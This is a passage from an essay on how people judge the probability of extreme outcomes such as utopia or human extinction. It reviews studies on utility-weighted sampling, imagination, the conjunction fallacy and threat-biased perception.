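An outcome should come to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far it lies above or below the average. The person doesn't know E, however, because E is what she is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that she substitutes the average result of similar decisions in the past, or zero if she has no reason to expect either a gain or a loss. With zero, the rule becomes

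q(o) ∝ p(o) · |u(o)|

In utility-weighted sampling, the chance that a future comes to mind first is proportional to its probability multiplied by the absolute value of its utility. Suppose Ruth considers two futures, a healthy, prosperous world worth 1,000 units, which has a 1% chance, and a slightly improved world worth 1 unit, which has a 99% chance. The products are 10 and 0.99, so the prosperous world comes to mind first 10/10.99 of the time, or about 91%. A catastrophe worth −1,000 units with the same 1% chance would come to mind just as often, because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

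The figure of 91% depends on measuring utility from zero. If Ruth measured from the true expected utility, which is 10.99 in this example, both products would be 9.89 and each future would come to mind half the time. The wonderful future would still come to mind fifty times as often as its probability warrants. The derivation concentrates on variance, which is best justified when there are many samples, but the theory is about people who have time for only a few.

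### Why the correction falls short

The weights are supposed to undo the oversampling. In Ruth's example they are proportional to 1/|u|, so each thought of the wonderful future counts for 0.001 and each thought of the ordinary one counts for 1. To estimate the probability of the wonderful future, she adds up the weights of the thoughts in which it occurred and divides by the total weight of all her thoughts. If each future comes to mind once, her estimate is 0.001/1.001, or about 0.1%, which is too low. But if only the wonderful future comes to mind, the two sums are equal and her estimate is 100%.

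| Futures Ruth imagines | Chance that all of them are the wonderful one | Her average estimate (true probability 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 1.1% |

People also have general knowledge, so they would rarely declare a wonderful future certain just because it was the only one they had imagined. The calculation shows the direction of the error and why it shrinks as people consider more possibilities. When Lieder and colleagues fitted their models to people's choices in several experiments, the best-fitting number of samples ranged from one to ten. They caution that these values may not match the brain's real limits, so people's biases could be larger than an efficient use of their time would justify.

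One might expect the overestimation to keep growing with value, so that a future worth a trillion units would seem vastly more probable than one worth a thousand. The theory implies that it levels off. Lieder and colleagues give the relative overestimation, which is the error divided by the true frequency, as

(f̂ − f) / f = (1/s) · (c − 1 / |u − ū|)

where f̂ is the estimated frequency, f the true one, ū the reference point and c an upper limit. As an event's distance from the reference point rises from 1 to 10, the last fraction falls from 1 to 0.1, which adds 0.9/s to the overestimation. Going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.09/s, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.009/s. The same thing happens in Ruth's example. With a single simulation, her average estimate is 91% if the wonderful future is worth 1,000 units, 99% if it is worth 10,000 and 99.99% if it is worth a million. By then the wonderful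 future already takes up nearly all her imagination.

So if someone persuades Ruth that the healthy world is a thousand times better than she had thought, this mechanism can't multiply her probability by a thousand as well. But the limit is loose for improbable outcomes, because a future with a 1% chance can seem at most a hundred times too likely, while one with a one-in-a-million chance could seem up to a million times too likely.

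### Murders, headaches and divorces

To test the prediction, Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online and asked how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015. They paid a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. Participants also rated how good or bad each event was, and how extreme it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the events, including being elected president, were attention checks, and the researchers excluded 22 people who failed at least one. The other 37 events were 30 stressful life events, four kinds of death and three more mundane experiences, such as going to the cinema.

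The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency. The rank correlation between average extremity and average relative overestimation was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The correlation was only 0.14 for individual judgements. In the table, a relative overestimation of 0 means a correct answer and 1 means an answer twice the true frequency.

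| Event | Judged extremity | Relative overestimation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 93 | 159 |
| Suicide | 93 | 9 |
| Fatal accident | 90 | 35 |
| Death of a partner | 86 | 1.01 |
| Major injury or illness | 85 | −0.22 |
| Divorce | 59 | 0.27 |
| Career change | 32 | −0.24 |
| Moving home | 26 | −0.52 |
| Headache | 20 | −0.04 |

The errors for injury and headache were not statistically significant. People judged all of the first five events to be very extreme, but their errors ranged from a slight underestimate to a very large overestimate. Something besides extremity must have affected their answers.

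Rarity is one possible explanation. The more extreme events on the list were also rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between extremity and frequency, and people overestimate how often rare events happen for reasons unrelated to value. Suppose someone is unsure of the figures and always guesses halfway between the truth and a typical answer of one million. If 10,000 people experienced an event, she will say 505,000, which is about fifty times the true number. If ten million experienced it, she will say 5.5 million, which is too low. She would make these errors even if the events were all equally trivial. If the rank correlation between rarity and overestimation was about 0.69, rarity could account for the whole result, because 0.67 × 0.69 is 0.46. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further experiments to separate the effects of rarity and extremity.

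News coverage is another possible cause, at least for events such as murder. Journalists select extreme cases, so a person who gets most of her examples from the news might overestimate how often people kill one another, even if she remembers those examples accurately.

Even without these problems, we could learn little from the study about wonderful outcomes, because nearly all the events were bad and none was as good as murder is bad. The correlation would fit if extremity made both good and bad events seem more likely, but it would fit equally well if people overestimated only the events they dread.

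### Memory for gains and losses

Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2014) avoided the problem of rarity by making extreme and ordinary outcomes equally common. Lieder and colleagues describe two of the 2014 experiments, in which people repeatedly chose between doors on a screen to earn points. One door always gave 20 points and another always took away 20. A third gave 40 points or nothing, with equal chances, and a fourth took away 40 points or nothing. Participants usually had to choose between the two gain doors or between the two loss doors. After 288 choices, they reported the first outcome that each door brought to mind and estimated how probable each outcome was.

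These questions measured belief as well as memory. For both risky doors, most people thought of the 40 points before zero. They also judged the loss of 40 more frequent than the zero from the same door, although the two had been equally likely. They did not make the same error for the gain of 40. Lieder and colleagues' learning model reproduces this difference, but its best-fitting parameters imply that participants began the game expecting outcomes to average 560 points, when the highest possible outcome was 40. With that expectation, a gain of 40 is less surprising than zero. Participants probably did not expect so much, so the missing effect for gains still needs an explanation.

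In the second experiment, Madan and colleagues added 40 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points. The best outcome was now 80 points, and people overestimated its frequency relative to the ordinary outcome of 40. People had not overestimated the best outcome's relative frequency in the first experiment, although it came to mind easily in both.

A later paper, *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, reports similar memory tests from two experiments in which the extreme outcomes were 0 and 80 points. In every group, more people thought of the extreme outcome first. All groups but one also judged it more likely than the less extreme outcome, and the exception again involved the high-value options. So the evidence that extremity affects belief is somewhat more consistent for bad outcomes than for good ones.

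People's choices in these games show a clearer effect for gains. In the first of Madan and colleagues' experiments, people picked the risky door 45% of the time for gains and 35% of the time for losses. In the second, they picked it 55% and 14% of the time. People would choose this way if they gave extra weight to the best and worst outcomes, because a risky gain would then look more attractive and a risky loss would look worse. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2014) found the same tendency in a series of choice experiments. When they added doors that could win or lose twice as much in one experiment, the difference between gains and losses became much smaller for the original doors. The same 40 points seem to have had less influence once they were no longer the most extreme result available.

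This suggests that what counts as extreme depends on what else a person has in mind. Lieder and colleagues account for this in their model by dividing each payoff by the range of payoffs in the situation. The end of disease is the extreme outcome if Ruth compares it only with slightly better hospitals, but it may seem almost moderate next to human extinction or a galaxy full of flourishing people. Researchers still disagree about how people make such comparisons. In *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, Holwerda and Newell ran two experiments to test whether the best and worst outcomes have a special influence or whether an outcome's influence grows with its distance from the middle. They found some evidence that distance affects memory, but neither idea fully explained people's choices.

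Choices also leave it unclear whether people's probabilities or their values had changed. The earlier experiments in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, which also used equally likely outcomes, found that people's usual attitudes to risky gains and losses reversed when they learned the odds from experience. The paper suggests that experience may change how much a large reward seems worth, which would affect people's choices even if they judged the odds correctly.

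### When an extreme outcome is also rare

A 50% chance of 40 points is very different from a 1% chance of utopia. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) tested a closer case, in which the extreme outcome was both the largest and the least common. The researchers assigned 250 students to two groups. One group chose between a sure gain of 4 points and a door that gave 40 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. They also faced the same choice with losses.

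These students took the gamble 24% of the time for gains and 79% of the time for losses. They acted as if the extreme outcome, gaining or losing 40 points, were less likely than it really was. If they had overweighted its small probability, they would have preferred to gamble for gains and play safe with losses.

In the other group, the risky door gave or took away 40 points 90% of the time and otherwise left the score unchanged, while the safe door gave or took away 36 points. These students neglected the rare outcome, zero, even more. They gambled 91% of the time for gains, when zero was the disappointing result, and 7% of the time for losses, when it was the lucky one. Mason and colleagues conclude that extremity partly made up for rarity, because the first group's rates were less lopsided, at 79% for losses and 24% for gains. But they compare 91% for gains with 79% for losses, and 24%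 for gains with 7% for losses, so a general preference for gambling with gains would have produced the same gaps.

A model in which people recall three past results at random reproduced the neglect of rare outcomes. An outcome with a 10% chance of occurring will be absent from three random memories 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). To reproduce the effect of extremity as well, Mason and colleagues had to make the model slightly more likely to recall extreme results.

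Elston, Leuthold and colleagues (2024) found a rather different pattern in *Extreme Outcomes Accentuate Overweighting of Low Probabilities and Underweighting of High Probabilities*. In three preregistered experiments, people chose between sure outcomes and gambles of equal expected value. They were especially keen on gambles with a 20% chance of a gain and especially wary of those with a 20% chance of a loss. These preferences weakened or reversed when the chance was 50% or 80%. How extreme the outcomes were also affected people's choices.

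A variant of utility-weighted sampling would predict something like this. For choices between two described options, Lieder and colleagues suppose that people mainly imagine situations in which the options would turn out very differently. Take a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p*, and a sure payment of *px*. Winning would leave the gambler better off by x − px, and losing would leave her worse off by px. Multiplying each difference by its probability gives

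p · (x − px) = (1 − p) · px = p(1 − p)x

so winning and losing come to mind equally often, whatever *p* is. The gambler thinks too much about winning when the chance is 20% and too little when it is 80%. Elston and colleagues' participants learned the odds from experience instead of reading them, so the variant does not strictly apply to them. It also concerns how people compare two options, whereas Ruth is only trying to judge what will happen.

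Both sets of experiments measured choices, which may differ from beliefs even about the same event. *Self-truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* notes that people who learn from experience tend to overestimate how often rare events happen but give them too little weight in their decisions. Mason and colleagues' students might therefore have estimated the chance of 40 points at more than 10% if asked.

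### Can excitement pass for evidence?

A different explanation would apply even to someone who remembered every outcome accurately. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed that people with a stake in an outcome become aroused and mistake their arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. A football fan's heart beats faster when she thinks about her team winning the final, and a win seems more likely to her than it does to someone with no interest in the game. She could make the same mistake when she thinks about her team losing.

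Vosgerau tested this in four studies. In the first, arousal increased people's likelihood judgements. The second indicated that they were misattributing the arousal that came from having a stake in the outcome, and in the third they did this for both desirable and undesirable events. In the fourth, optimism and pessimism affected football fans' judgements. He concluded that wishful thinking might be less common than psychologists believed, because some of the apparent effect of hope came from having a stake in the outcome, whether good or bad.

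Later work casts serious doubt on this account. *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis* (De Molière and Harris, 2016) reports that neither repeating Vosgerau's procedures nor testing the idea in new ways reproduced his results. A Bayesian meta-analysis of the combined data, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, favoured there being none. Harris had helped to develop a competing explanation, but the failed replications are still the best available evidence on Vosgerau's. Arousal might matter more when people contemplate something as large as extinction than when they watch football, but the original four studies do not justify assuming so.

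### The safer mistake

The competing explanation is that the consequences of being wrong affect people's probability judgements. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed participants an objective and unambiguous display of an event's probability. Participants judged a controllable event more likely when it was severe than when it was more neutral. Differences in memory or news coverage are unlikely to have caused this, since the display gave participants the relevant information.

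Harris and colleagues suggest that people prefer to err on the high side, for the same reason as the patient in Weber's skin cancer example. Suppose an engineer thinks that the chance of a dam failing is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 10%. Her best estimate is 5%. If each percentage point of underestimation costs four times as much as a point of overestimation, though, she does best to report 8%. At that figure there is an 80% chance that she is already too high and a 20% chance that she is too low. Raising it a little further would add 0.8 × 1 to her expected cost and save 0.2 × 4, which is the same amount. More generally, the best figure is the one that the true chance has a probability of

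cost of underestimating / (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

of falling below. If underestimation were 99 times as costly, she should report 9.9%.

The engineer could go back to 5% if a colleague offered her a reward for the most accurate figure and promised that nobody would use it to decide on repairs, so she has not deceived herself. On this account, she would also shade her estimate more when she was less certain, and would have no reason to shade it if she knew the chance exactly. For good outcomes, the direction of the shading depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to fund research might lose more by underestimating a cure's chances, while a patient deciding whether to give up an established treatment might lose more by overestimating them.

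This explanation depends on the outcome being controllable. Underestimating the danger to a dam is harmful because the engineer could have strengthened it, but Ruth has no special influence over world affairs and would lose little by underestimating the risk of extinction. If her estimate still rose with the severity of the outcome, the difference in harm between overestimating and underestimating would be a poor explanation, unless she had carried over a habit from situations in which caution helps. Public officials, and experts who advise them, do have reasons to lean towards the safer mistake.

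When experts report a higher probability for an outcome because it is severe, anyone who uses their figures in an expected-value calculation will count severity twice. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −1,000 units and an expert's best estimate of its probability is 5%, so it contributes −50 to expected value. If the expert reports 8% because the catastrophe would be so terrible, the contribution becomes −80. A cautious figure can be sensible as a direct guide to action, but it is the wrong input for a calculation that accounts for the size of the harm separately.

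Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by trying to remove the effect:

| Explanation | What should weaken the effect |
| --- | --- |
| Extreme outcomes come to mind too often | Giving people time to imagine many outcomes, including ordinary ones |
| People mistake arousal for likelihood | Giving people another explanation for their arousal |
| People choose the less costly error | Making sure that nothing depends on the estimate except its accuracy |

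### Outcomes that nobody remembers

In the door experiments, people had already seen the extreme outcome many times, but nobody has experienced the end of disease or the end of humankind. This matters for utility-weighted sampling because, in Lieder and colleagues' memory-based version, each experience leaves a trace whose strength depends on how extreme it was. If a gambler has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once, and she measures both results from zero, the win will come to mind 1,000/2,345 of the time, or about 43%, although it happened only once in 1,346 games. If she had never won, she would have no trace of a win, and the jackpot would not come to mind at all.

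The same mechanism could lead some people to neglect an unprecedented future and others to overestimate its probability. Someone who has never thought about human extinction may treat it as if it could not happen, as the students did with rare results they had seen only occasionally. Someone who has spent years reading and writing about extinction has imagined many examples of it, all of them extreme. If these affect her judgement as memories of real events would, she will overestimate the probability of extinction, and someone who has thought for as long about utopia will overestimate the probability of utopia. No experiment with doors and points has tested this, because it would require people who have only imagined an outcome and never experienced it.

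## Does picturing an outcome vividly make it seem more likely?

Imagining an outcome can change how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll chose which result each student imagined, so the students' political hopes can't easily explain the difference. Imagining a victory also gave them no news about the campaign.

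Carroll also asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season bowl game, but imagining a good season had no such effect on predictions of the team's win-loss record. Perhaps a bowl game is easier to picture than a season's record, but the result also suggests that imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely.

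Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked some people to imagine winning a contest and others to imagine being arrested for a crime. Both groups came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them, so the effect does not require a welcome outcome. In a further experiment, the researchers asked some homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and described its advantages to others. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest. But homeowners decide for themselves whether to subscribe, and imagining the service may have made it seem more attractive without affecting any judgement of probability.

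Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985, reprinted in 2002) told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused headaches, muscle aches and low energy, which most people can easily picture having. Others read that it caused an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who tried to imagine having it judged themselves more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar and less likely when they were unfamiliar.

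Severity can't explain why imagining the disease lowered the students' estimates. An inflamed liver sounds worse than a headache, but students who only read about the disease had the same description as those who imagined it. Those who imagined it seem to have treated their difficulty in doing so as evidence that they were unlikely to get it. Similarly, someone who struggles to list eight things she does that endanger her heart may conclude that her heart is in little danger.

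### Taking a possibility as true

Carroll explained his results by availability, since an outcome that people have just imagined comes to mind more easily. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people imagined or explained a possibility and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine that something has happened, people have to temporarily assume it is true. They then consider how well it fits the evidence, and they remain more confident of it after they stop imagining it.

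Koehler thought that this temporary assumption changes how people frame the problem, how they evaluate evidence and what further information they look for. Suppose Ruth imagines that disease has ended by 2150. She now thinks about how it ended, when she should be asking whether it will. She sees vaccines and falling child mortality as early steps towards ending disease, and if she reads further, she will probably look for treatments that could be the next steps. She won't think much about worlds in which medicine keeps improving and people still fall ill.

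Suppose Ruth starts with a 10% probability that disease will end. She thinks child mortality had a 90% chance of falling as it has if disease is going to end, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The trend is only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely if disease is going to end, so by Bayes' theorem it should raise her probability to about 11%. If she neglects the alternative and vaguely supposes that the trend would be half as likely if disease isn't going to end, the ratio is 2 and her probability rises to 18%. Her probability rises too far because she underestimates how well the trend fits other futures, even though she judges correctly how well it fits the one she is imagining.

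According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should make them more confident of it, whether or not they picture it. This fits Carroll's finding that students who both imagined and explained a result were no different from those who only imagined it. It fits less well with the finding about the disease that was hard to picture, since the students who tried to imagine it were presumably also trying to assume that they had caught it. Koehler could reply that assuming a hypothesis is true raises confidence only if people manage to build a plausible account from it, and that these students did not.

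Merely naming an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) gave 30 students pairs of Hebrew words and asked them to estimate what percentage of people, on hearing the first word, would give the second as the first word that came to mind. The average estimate was 49.6%, and the true average was 9.4%. For pairs where people gave the second word about 4% of the time, the students guessed about 62%. They were much closer with unrelated pairs, so they weren't just choosing high numbers. Koriat and colleagues think that seeing the second word drew the students' attention to whatever in the first word was connected with it, and that the students gave too little weight to the many other possible answers.

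Nobody hopes or fears that a stranger will answer one word with another, so value did not contribute to these very large overestimates. Nor were the students told to imagine or explain anything. If a survey asks only about extinction, or only about the end of disease, respondents may overestimate its probability for the same reason. Without a neutral outcome for comparison, a researcher could mistake this for an effect of extremity. The size of the error is hard to guess, because a word has hundreds of possible associations, most of which the students never considered, whereas disease will either end by 2150 or not.

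### A better story and a smaller chance

People usually make an imagined future more vivid by adding details. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested how such details affect probability judgements. In 1982 they asked 245 University of British Columbia students about possible events of the following year. Some students estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America in which more than 1,000 people would drown. Others estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing a flood in which more than 1,000 people would drown. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

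The averages can't both be right, because every flood of the second kind is also a flood of the first kind. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and since P(B | A) can't be more than 1, adding B can never raise the probability. It lowers it unless B is certain to accompany A.

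Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that disease will end by 2150. She then reads a story in which gene editing ends it, and she puts the chance of that method at 40% if disease does end. The story so far has a probability of 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. She then reads that the breakthrough came from an institute that several governments founded after a pandemic in the 2060s. If that detail has a 10% chance given the rest, the story's probability falls to 0.2%.

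| What the story contains | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Probability of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease ends by 2150 | – | 5% |
| … through gene editing | 40% | 2% |
| … after a pandemic leads governments to found an institute | 10% | 0.2% |

But the story is now easier to believe, because it has a cause, a motive and an order of events. Even details that are each very plausible can together make a scenario much less likely. If a scenario has ten details, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the probability that all of them are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

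A story can reasonably raise someone's estimate. A student who had forgotten about earthquakes might realise on reading the question that they can cause floods. She should then raise her probability for a flood of any kind, and keep her probability for an earthquake flood below it. Each student saw only one version, so perhaps no individual contradicted herself, and the group that read about the flood alone failed to think of enough causes. Even so, the extra detail led people to give a higher probability to a less probable event.

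Tversky and Kahneman found a larger gap when they asked 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul about the following year. The average estimate was 0.14% for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, which would raise the expected value of an outcome worth 1,000 units from 1.4 to 4.7.

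More than 1,000 people drown in both versions of the flood question, so detail seems to have affected the estimates through the quality of the explanation. The badness of the outcome need not have played any part. Some kinds of detail also make an outcome seem less likely. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) describes experiments in which adding information about an outcome's causes had this result. Such information may remind people how many things have to happen first, which they can overlook when a story leads them from one event to the next.

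### Vividness or value?

These experiments show that imagining something can affect expectations, but not whether the effect depends on how good or bad the imagined thing is. Testing that requires varying both the imagining and how good or bad the event is. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. For each combination, a student spent 12.5 seconds imagining an event that might happen within five years and would make her feel good, bad or neither. For example, she might have to imagine a bad event involving a certain friend, a café and her phone.

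The next day, the students imagined half of these events three more times. After a short break, they imagined all the events once and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5. Szpunar, Jing and colleagues later used the same procedure with 22 people in a brain scanner (*Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 2015). The table gives the average plausibility of events imagined once or four times that day.

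| Kind of event | 2013: once | 2013: four times | 2015: once | 2015: four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 2.47 | 2.81 | 2.72 | 3.04 |
| Bad | 2.27 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 2.67 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.69 | 3.08 |

In the 2013 study, repeatedly imagining good and bad events made them seem more plausible, while the small rise for neutral events was not statistically significant. But the emotional events started out less plausible than the neutral ones and only caught up with them, so this is not clear evidence that extremity strengthens the effect of imagination. In the 2015 study, neutral events gained at least as much plausibility as emotional ones, and bad events remained less plausible than the rest however often people imagined them. Both samples were small, so the studies support at most the conclusion that repeatedly imagining an event makes it seem more plausible. They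 do not establish that emotion plays a part.

Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility rather than likelihood because they feared that every likelihood estimate would be close to zero. Ruth might find it plausible that her friend will borrow her phone in a particular café and break it, but the probability that this will happen within five years is tiny. We therefore can't convert a rise of a third of a point on a plausibility scale into percentage points of probability. The rise may only mean that the event makes more sense to her than before.

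In the 2013 experiment, students also rated good events as more positive after imagining them four times (4.04 out of 5) than after imagining them once (3.61). Repeated imagining had raised both the events' value and their plausibility. So if people who think a great deal about a wonderful future rate it as both better and more likely than other people do, the imagining could have raised each rating separately, without the value affecting the probability. In the experiment, plausibility ratings tended to rise most among students who had found the events more arousing, more detailed and easier to imagine, and not especially among those whose feelings about the events had changed.

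In a more recent experiment, reported in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), 187 students wrote down their own goals for the next week, the next year and the next five to ten years. They rated, from 0 to 6, how likely they were to achieve each of their nine most important goals. One group then vividly imagined, three times for each goal, that they had achieved it, spending 15 seconds each time. Other groups imagined unrelated good events, imagined neutral scenes or searched arrays of letters for a tilted one.

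Imagining success did not make it seem more likely. Immediately afterwards, the groups' ratings did not differ reliably. Ten minutes later, the students who had imagined achieving their goals gave ratings 0.31 points lower than the letter-search group, after adjusting for their original ratings and for how emotional they had found the task. But imagining success was about 3.5 points more emotional than looking for tilted letters, and each point of emotionality went with a rating 0.08 points higher. Without the adjustment for emotionality, the difference is about −0.31 + 3.5 × 0.08 = −0.03, which is practically zero. The lower ratings are therefore weak evidence that imagining success discourages people, but there is no sign of the expected rise either. The students had started with averages above 4.6 out of 6, and had perhaps pictured these goals many times already.

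Some of the same researchers had earlier inferred people's expectations from how quickly they answered true-or-false questions (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2024, *The implicit power of positive thinking*). Imagining good events made participants readier to affirm that they did not expect *bad* ones. Participants had not pictured the absence of bad events, so a generally more hopeful outlook explains this result better than vividness does.

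In six experiments with 4,007 people, Hong, Longoni and Morwitz (2023), in *Proximity bias*, found that people judged good outcomes more likely, and bad outcomes less likely, when the decision was made nearby. In one experiment, 340 students imagined trying to rebook a cancelled flight to Iceland, with the decision resting with an airline employee who was either close by or far away. If vividness alone made outcomes seem more likely, anything that made them feel closer and more real should have that effect whether they were good or bad. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to wishful thinking. They argue that nearness makes good outcomes seem better and bad ones worse, which strengthens people's wishes and therefore the effect of those wishes on their judgements.

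They varied distance, not how clearly people pictured the outcome, so this tests vividness only indirectly. The effect also disappeared when the outcome mattered little to the person judging it or happened to someone irrelevant to them. Ruth won't be alive in 2150. If she doesn't feel that the end of disease would benefit her or anyone close to her, a more vivid description might not strengthen her wishes in this way.

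### When feelings drown out the odds

Sometimes people already know the probability, and vividness affects only how they respond to it. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The higher chance therefore raised the median payment 18-fold for the money but only about 1.4-fold for the shock.

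Inferring people's beliefs from these payments would give absurd results. Avoiding an almost certain shock was worth $10, so a payment of $7 would suggest that someone thought a shock about 70% likely. But the researchers had told her that the chance was 1%, and nothing suggests that she doubted them. Like Nadia, she has a sound belief but acts as if the probability were higher. Rottenstreich and Hsee explained the pattern by proposing that probability weighting is flatter for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. Even a small chance of a shock is frightening, and raising the chance adds little to the fear. At 99%, people paid less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20, so strong feelings did not make them act as if every probability were higher.

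A better-known experiment in the same paper involved a good outcome. Only 40 people took part, choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% preferred the money, but when each had a 1% chance, 65% preferred the kiss. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with thousands of participants for *Many Labs 2* (2018), a project in which laboratories around the world tried to reproduce 28 psychological findings, and did not find the shift towards the kiss.

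The general claim has some other support. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* points out that most studies of risky choice use money, although people also make choices about chemotherapy and marriage. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) had people choose between medicines with different side effects, and between lotteries with monetary losses they had rated as bad as the side effects. People's choices between medicines depended less on the probabilities. But emotion may not be the reason. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argued that money is special because it is a number. People can easily calculate 1% of $20, but there is no obvious way to take 1% of a shock or a side effect, even one that arouses little emotion.

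Extinction and utopia are not sums of money either, so on both explanations people's decisions about them may change too little when the odds change. Suppose Ruth would give £50 to eliminate a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction, and would also give £50 if the risk were one in ten thousand. We could learn almost nothing from her donations about how likely she thinks extinction is. The problem is worse than in the laboratory, where participants are given the correct probability in writing. Ruth has to estimate it herself, and if it makes no difference to how she feels or what she gives, she has little reason to work out whether it is 1% or 0.01%.

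### Futures that are hard to picture

People tend to picture distant events less vividly than near ones. Jim Davies describes one piece of evidence in Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn't Into the Future* (2022). Sangil Lee and his colleagues had people imagine things that varied in how concrete and how pleasant they were, and identified a pattern of brain activity associated with vividness. When people then considered delayed rewards, this pattern was weaker for longer delays. Lee was studying why people value distant rewards less, and did not ask how likely the rewards seemed. But if picturing an outcome vividly also makes it seem more likely, distance could make an outcome seem both less valuable and less likely. Ruth would then underrate both how good the healthy world of 2150 would be and how probable it is.

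Unfamiliarity, as well as distance, can make a future hard to picture. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a framework for explaining why some climate futures guide action while others are ignored, argues that people can build a familiar sequence of events from what they already know, while an unprecedented future takes much more imagination. It also separates plausibility from probability, which is a useful precaution here. A world without disease is hard to picture partly because it consists of things that don't happen. Human extinction is hard to picture from the inside because nobody is left to see it. People who try may instead picture a possible cause, such as an explosion or an epidemic, which humankind might survive.

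The students who tried and failed to imagine an inflamed liver are perhaps the closest laboratory parallel to people who can't picture an extreme future. If people treat that failure as evidence that the outcome won't happen, they will judge extreme futures too unlikely, whether they long for them or dread them. But this extrapolates a long way from one invented illness. People who can't picture 2150 may also give up trying and look at trends instead, in which case their difficulty would do no harm.

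A story can make an extreme future easier to picture, but it shows only one version of that future. Suppose that ten different catastrophes could end humankind by 2150, that each has a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that only one of them can be the cause. The chance of extinction is then 5%. Ruth has seen a persuasive film about one of the catastrophes and puts its chance at 1%, which is twice the true figure. She ignores the other nine because she can't picture them, so she also puts the total chance of extinction at 1%, which is a fifth of the true figure.

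## What changes when the outcome is poorly understood?

Ruth's film showed her how one catastrophe might unfold, but for many extreme futures, people have no clear idea of what would happen, have no similar cases to learn from, and don't agree on which facts matter. This ignorance could distort probability judgements in two ways. When the evidence is open to several interpretations, people may choose the one they hope is true. When they don't know what number to give, they may take one from the wording of the question. This second error can look like an effect of value, even though it can occur when people don't care about the answer.

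### Fear and ambiguous evidence

Engelmann and colleagues studied the first possibility with threats. In four experiments, 1,116 people said which of two patterns they saw on a screen. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it leaned left or right. If the patch actually leaned in the direction designated as dangerous, the participant had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock to the wrist within the next eight seconds. The answer did not affect the shock, and accuracy could earn money, so participants did best by reporting what they saw. The dangerous direction varied, so a general preference for answering "left" could not explain the results.

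The other three experiments ran online and threatened people with losing money.

| People | Threat | What they had to judge | Drop in accuracy when the true answer was the threatening one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | electric shock | the tilt of a patch | about 4 percentage points |
| 221 | losing 10p or £5 | the tilt of a patch | 17 points |
| 426 | losing £1 | the main tilt of eight patches in a row | 4.4 points |
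| 409 | losing £1 | which of two colours most of 100 dots had | 8.5 points |

Across all four experiments, people were right 78.0% of the time about safe patterns and 69.7% of the time about threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so their advantage over chance was nearly a third smaller for threatening patterns. In every experiment, the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. With shocks, it was about 2 percentage points for the clearest patterns and about 8 for the hardest.

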